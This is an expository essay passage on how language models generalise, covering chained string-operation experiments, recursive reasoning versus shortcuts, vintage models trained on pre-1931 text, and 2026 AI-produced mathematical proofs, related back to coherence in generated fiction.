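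If the steps in the new problem differ from those in training, the bound gets an extra term for each step. This term is the largest difference, across all the predictors the method might choose, between a predictor's loss on the training version of the step and its loss on the new version. Subtracting one from three is familiar, but recognising that a half-hearted "I'll see what I can do" isn't a promise may not be. We can't work out from the theorem how large that difference is for a chatbot.

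Liang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, to perform operations on strings of Greek letters, such as reversing and rotating them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Practice | Steps written out | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Yes | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| Chains of three | Yes | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
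| Chains of three | No | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |

A model clearly does better on chains of operations longer than any in training when it writes out the steps. Writing them out also helped with new combinations of operations. When the model had practised one operation only by itself and the others also in chains, it still solved 67 to 87 per cent of the problems with nine operations, depending on which operation that was.

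In the first row, however, accuracy fell more than the extra steps alone would explain. If every step were equally easy, 91.8 per cent on three operations would imply 0.918³, or 77 per cent, on nine, but the model's accuracy was 22 per cent. Steps that look identical to a person were apparently less familiar to the model in a longer chain, perhaps because it had never had to copy such a long list of remaining operations.

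The notes also have to be complete. When Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations and the current input from the notes, accuracy on seven operations fell from 85 to 68 per cent. A writer who notes only that Ines "made another promise" would likewise have trouble with a next scene that depended on how many stones she had.

### Hiding the rest of the page

Complete notes can also contain clues that mislead a model. Yang and colleagues, whose planted shortcuts made Transformers fail at arithmetic they had otherwise mastered, also explain why hiding part of the text can help. They compared ordinary written reasoning with recursive models, which solve each subproblem in a separate, fresh text and pass back only the answer.

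One of their problems is add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. The model handles it as follows.

1. To add, it first needs square(double(2)), so it opens a new text containing only that.
2. To square, it needs double(2), so it opens another. The result there is 4.
3. The second text receives the 4 and squares it. This gives 16, of which only the 6 counts.
4. The first text receives the 6, adds 1 and gives the answer 7.

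In ordinary reasoning, all the intermediate work stays in the context, and the network can use any of it at any point. Suppose that in every training problem the innermost result happens to equal the final answer. Copying that number is then a simpler rule than doing the arithmetic, and it fits the training data perfectly. A recursive model can't learn to copy the number, because it isn't in the model's context when the model gives the final answer.

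Yang and colleagues prove that hiding the rest of the page hardly matters for problems like those in training. Ordinary reasoning can imitate recursive reasoning with little overhead, and with enough examples it does about as well. The two differ on other problems. If the ordinary model has learned a rule for the full page that is shorter than any rule that works on the subproblem alone, it must get some subproblem wrong in isolation, even though it solved that same subproblem within a training example.

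In the experiment with the copied number, ordinary reasoning was always right as long as that number happened to match the correct answer. Once the researchers made the two differ, it was right 7 per cent of the time and gave the number it had learned to copy the other 93 per cent. The recursive model was right 87 per cent of the time.

Longer problems had a similar effect without any planted shortcut. Both models were almost perfect on problems whose full working was no longer than in training. When the working was one and a half to two times the training limit, the ordinary reasoning model scored 14 per cent, hardly better than guessing a digit, and the recursive model scored 99.6 per cent. Beyond five times the limit, the recursive model fell to 76 per cent, because some of the separate texts were longer than any it had been trained on.

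The guarantee for recursive models covers subproblems from training, even in new surroundings, but not new subproblems. The networks in these experiments also had just six layers. Fiction is harder than arithmetic to divide into subproblems. A program could ask in a separate text how many stones someone has after making a promise with two already in her pocket, which would leave out the familiar plot where payment ends every burden. But whether Ines has made a promise at all may depend on the tone of a conversation three pages earlier, and someone has to decide whether to include that conversation in the separate text.

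### Models that have read nothing since 1930

Vintage models are fairly large language models trained only on texts from before a certain date, so their training data should not include later inventions. They are a compromise between small networks with known training data and chatbots with unknown training data.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that prompting current models to write like people of the past did not give convincing results, and that only training from scratch on period texts can guarantee that later ideas are absent. GPT-1914, the study's own model trained this way, was small and wrote less fluently than the real sources.

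The largest vintage model in the spring of 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a modern model on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

The newest text talkie was supposed to have read dates from 1930, before digital computers existed and about sixty years before Python. Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models of several sizes could write new Python functions after seeing a few examples in the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but slowly improved with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a slightly altered copy of an example.

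In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

If the model changed a character at random, it was unlikely to get the line right. The line has about 80 characters, and each could turn into any of about 90 others, so a random change would be right about once in 7,000 attempts, or between one and two per cent of the time if given 100 attempts. But the model didn't need to guess at random. Books from before 1931 contain plenty of arithmetic, and a model that had learned to associate "decode" with reversal and plus with minus would have had only three signs in the line to try. That would still be applying old knowledge to a new notation,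 though only in a very small step.

A vintage model is useful for such tests only if its training data contains nothing from later years. Old books can have modern introductions, and library records can give the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws, and the larger version produced facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few modern footnotes probably wouldn't teach a model Python, but they could easily contain the answers to a test about history or physics.

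Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over this with TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the texts, and when they later trained the model for conversation, they allowed only answers whose words appeared in the historical sources, apart from a few function words. They then measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after its cut-off date, while the modern model Llama 3.1 8B assigned about equal probabilities throughout.

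Training only on old texts keeps the data clean but produces a weaker model. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for an everyday scene from four choices, TypewriterLM scored 36 per cent, talkie 50, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, 66. Some of the scenes are modern, which puts models trained on old texts at a disadvantage. Bad scanning also weakens these models. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computation, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30 per cent of the benefit of training on human transcriptions. A vintage model's failure to write a longer program may therefore be due as much to misread pages as to the limits of generalisation.

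### Proofs that no training text contained

Open mathematical problems also act as a cut-off date, because no training text contains a correct proof of a famous conjecture that nobody has proved. A minor problem believed to be open might already have a proof in an obscure paper. Fluent nonsense is easy to write in mathematics, but a good checker will reject it.

Language models passed this test in 2026, on very hard problems. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discusses ten major problems that OpenAI's models had solved by early August. One solution was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which settled a leading question in group theory. Another was a proof about how fast certain Ramsey numbers grow, which Gowers, a mathematician, had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. He argues that the models are good at more than finding counterexamples, since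 they also prove difficult general statements. But he thought they couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because, given their speed, they would already have produced a flood of results.

Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a computer can check.

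A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859, appeared in November. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) explains that this proof and another, of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, rely on checks by software. One proof's author doesn't yet fully understand it.

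These proofs are much stronger evidence of reach than anything in the chess study or the letter puzzles. A model that only repeated stored arguments with small changes would not have settled questions that generations of experts had failed to answer. Not all the ingredients were new, since people supplied both the problems and the record of earlier work on them, as Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* Howard could still call the proofs interpolation, but if interpolation can produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, being restricted to it is no longer much of a limitation.

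### Rewards, search and checking

A proof by a language model is not necessarily evidence of what next-token prediction has taught it. At least three other things can contribute.

Reinforcement learning can teach a network things that no author ever wrote down. After pretraining a model to predict the next token in existing text, developers have it attempt many problems and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess program that Pleiss and colleagues used for comparison, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It lost an average of only 0.25 pawns per move across all three kinds of position.

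A model can also succeed through search. Suppose that it finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. The probability that it finds at least one in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. Long reasoning can work similarly, because the model can try an approach, detect a contradiction and start again. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, models that work through a task over many steps, spent 88 hours on one famous problem.

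Search is of little use without a way to recognise success. A proof checker such as Lean provides one by testing every inference against fixed rules and rejecting any argument with a gap, however convincing it sounds. Even if a model is wrong 999 times in 1,000, the proofs that pass the checker are correct. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

Pretraining presumably supplied the language of mathematics, its definitions and many known techniques. The programming test supports this indirectly, since talkie and its relatives, which were trained without code, did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Search also depends on pretraining, because a program that strung symbols together at random wouldn't find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in as many attempts as a computer could make. Even one valid proof in 1,000 attempts would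 require an excellent sense of what might work.

It is hard to tell from outside how much the base model, reinforcement learning and search each contributed. A developer could find out by giving the same problems to the model before and after reinforcement learning, allowing each version one attempt and then thousands, and running the same checker on all the results. Theory doesn't help much, because Liang and colleagues expressly leave reinforcement learning and search out of their analysis.

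This matters for the argument from fiction, whose fourth step says that a model extracted the relevant structure from its training texts. If the ability to write long proofs came mostly from rewards, the proofs show how far a trained network can reach, but not that it learned to do so from texts alone. The same doubt applies to stories by chatbots, which have also been trained with reinforcement learning, though usually with less exact rewards.

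### New theorems and new concepts

Dhar argued that models carry general structures of language into unfamiliar situations, but made an exception for theories that need new concepts. ARIA (2026), a British agency that funds research, describes a similar and common objection that models can uncover only simple derivations of rules they have already seen. The mathematics of 2026 counts heavily against this objection. Every theorem is a derivation from axioms, so the objection holds only if the derivations models find are all simple, and a derivation that escaped mathematicians for more than 150 years is not simple.

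*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a rule in many cases, deduction works out what a rule implies, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. The paper's example of abduction is Einstein's use of thought experiments to arrive at new axioms. A person in a closed lift can't tell whether an apple falls because of gravity or because the lift is accelerating upwards. From this Einstein drew the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which no existing data had contained.

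In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins, a sociologist of science, argues that scientists have to agree on what counts as data and invent words for what they find, and that a program outside their community can't take part in that. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, such as games with fixed rules, mathematics and clean sets of data. In the 1980s, enthusiasts said that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws, but people had given it data that already fitted those laws.

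The proofs of 2026 don't refute these narrower claims. In most of the celebrated cases, people had already stated the conjecture, and its wording determined what would count as success, whereas Einstein had no such statement to prove. The non-sofic group, for example, is a new object, but the concept of a sofic group is old, and mathematicians had already asked whether every group is sofic.

They don't confirm the claims either. Long proofs often introduce new definitions, some of which later become central concepts. A checker only verifies that the definitions work within the proof. People have to study a proof before they can tell whether one of its definitions is a fruitful new idea, and that will take time if even an author hasn't fully understood it. Dhar's exception may turn out to be right, but by late 2026 it was much narrower than it would have been a year earlier.

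Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, could test this reach more directly. Levine and colleagues mention a question from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence, provided that the training data included no later additions, such as footnotes, that revealed the theory. At present, little could be concluded from a failure, because a model that can hardly write two lines of Python from examples would probably also fail to follow the theory if someone explained it.

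### From boards and proofs back to stories

The chess results show that judging a story by its fluency can mislead. The models gave a short justification for every move, including the illegal ones. A story about the village could likewise have well-made sentences but describe stones that break the rule.

But a model that fails at random chess positions may still handle the village story. The models received each board as a compressed line of letters and digits, and to find a legal move they had to work out where some twenty pieces stood and which squares they attacked. The story of Ines involves a few people, one rule and small numbers, all in ordinary sentences. Stories about promises and burdens are also far more common in the training data than descriptions of impossible chessboards, so a model has had more training on the steps the story requires, even if their combination is new.

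Success in mathematics doesn't transfer directly to fiction either, because a story follows what its plot requires rather than what is true. If a character in a novel announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the next page has to show a reaction, such as applause, envy or a rival's counterexample, but it doesn't have to include the proof. A model trained to be right and a model trained to continue a story plausibly may use much of the same structure, but the one that is better at mathematics could still be worse at writing fiction.

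Fiction also has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. A program can check a few facts in a story, such as the number of stones, but not whether Teo's anger in the last scene follows from what his sister did in the first. Developers can therefore reward and select for only a small part of what makes a story coherent.

Where such a check exists, it can make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a chatbot gets every stone right in three drafts out of ten. Someone who asks for ten drafts and keeps the best will have a flawless count about 97 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.97. This is a good way to write a story, but for the argument from fiction, the number of drafts matters as much as the story. People who post an impressive story online rarely mention how many drafts they discarded.
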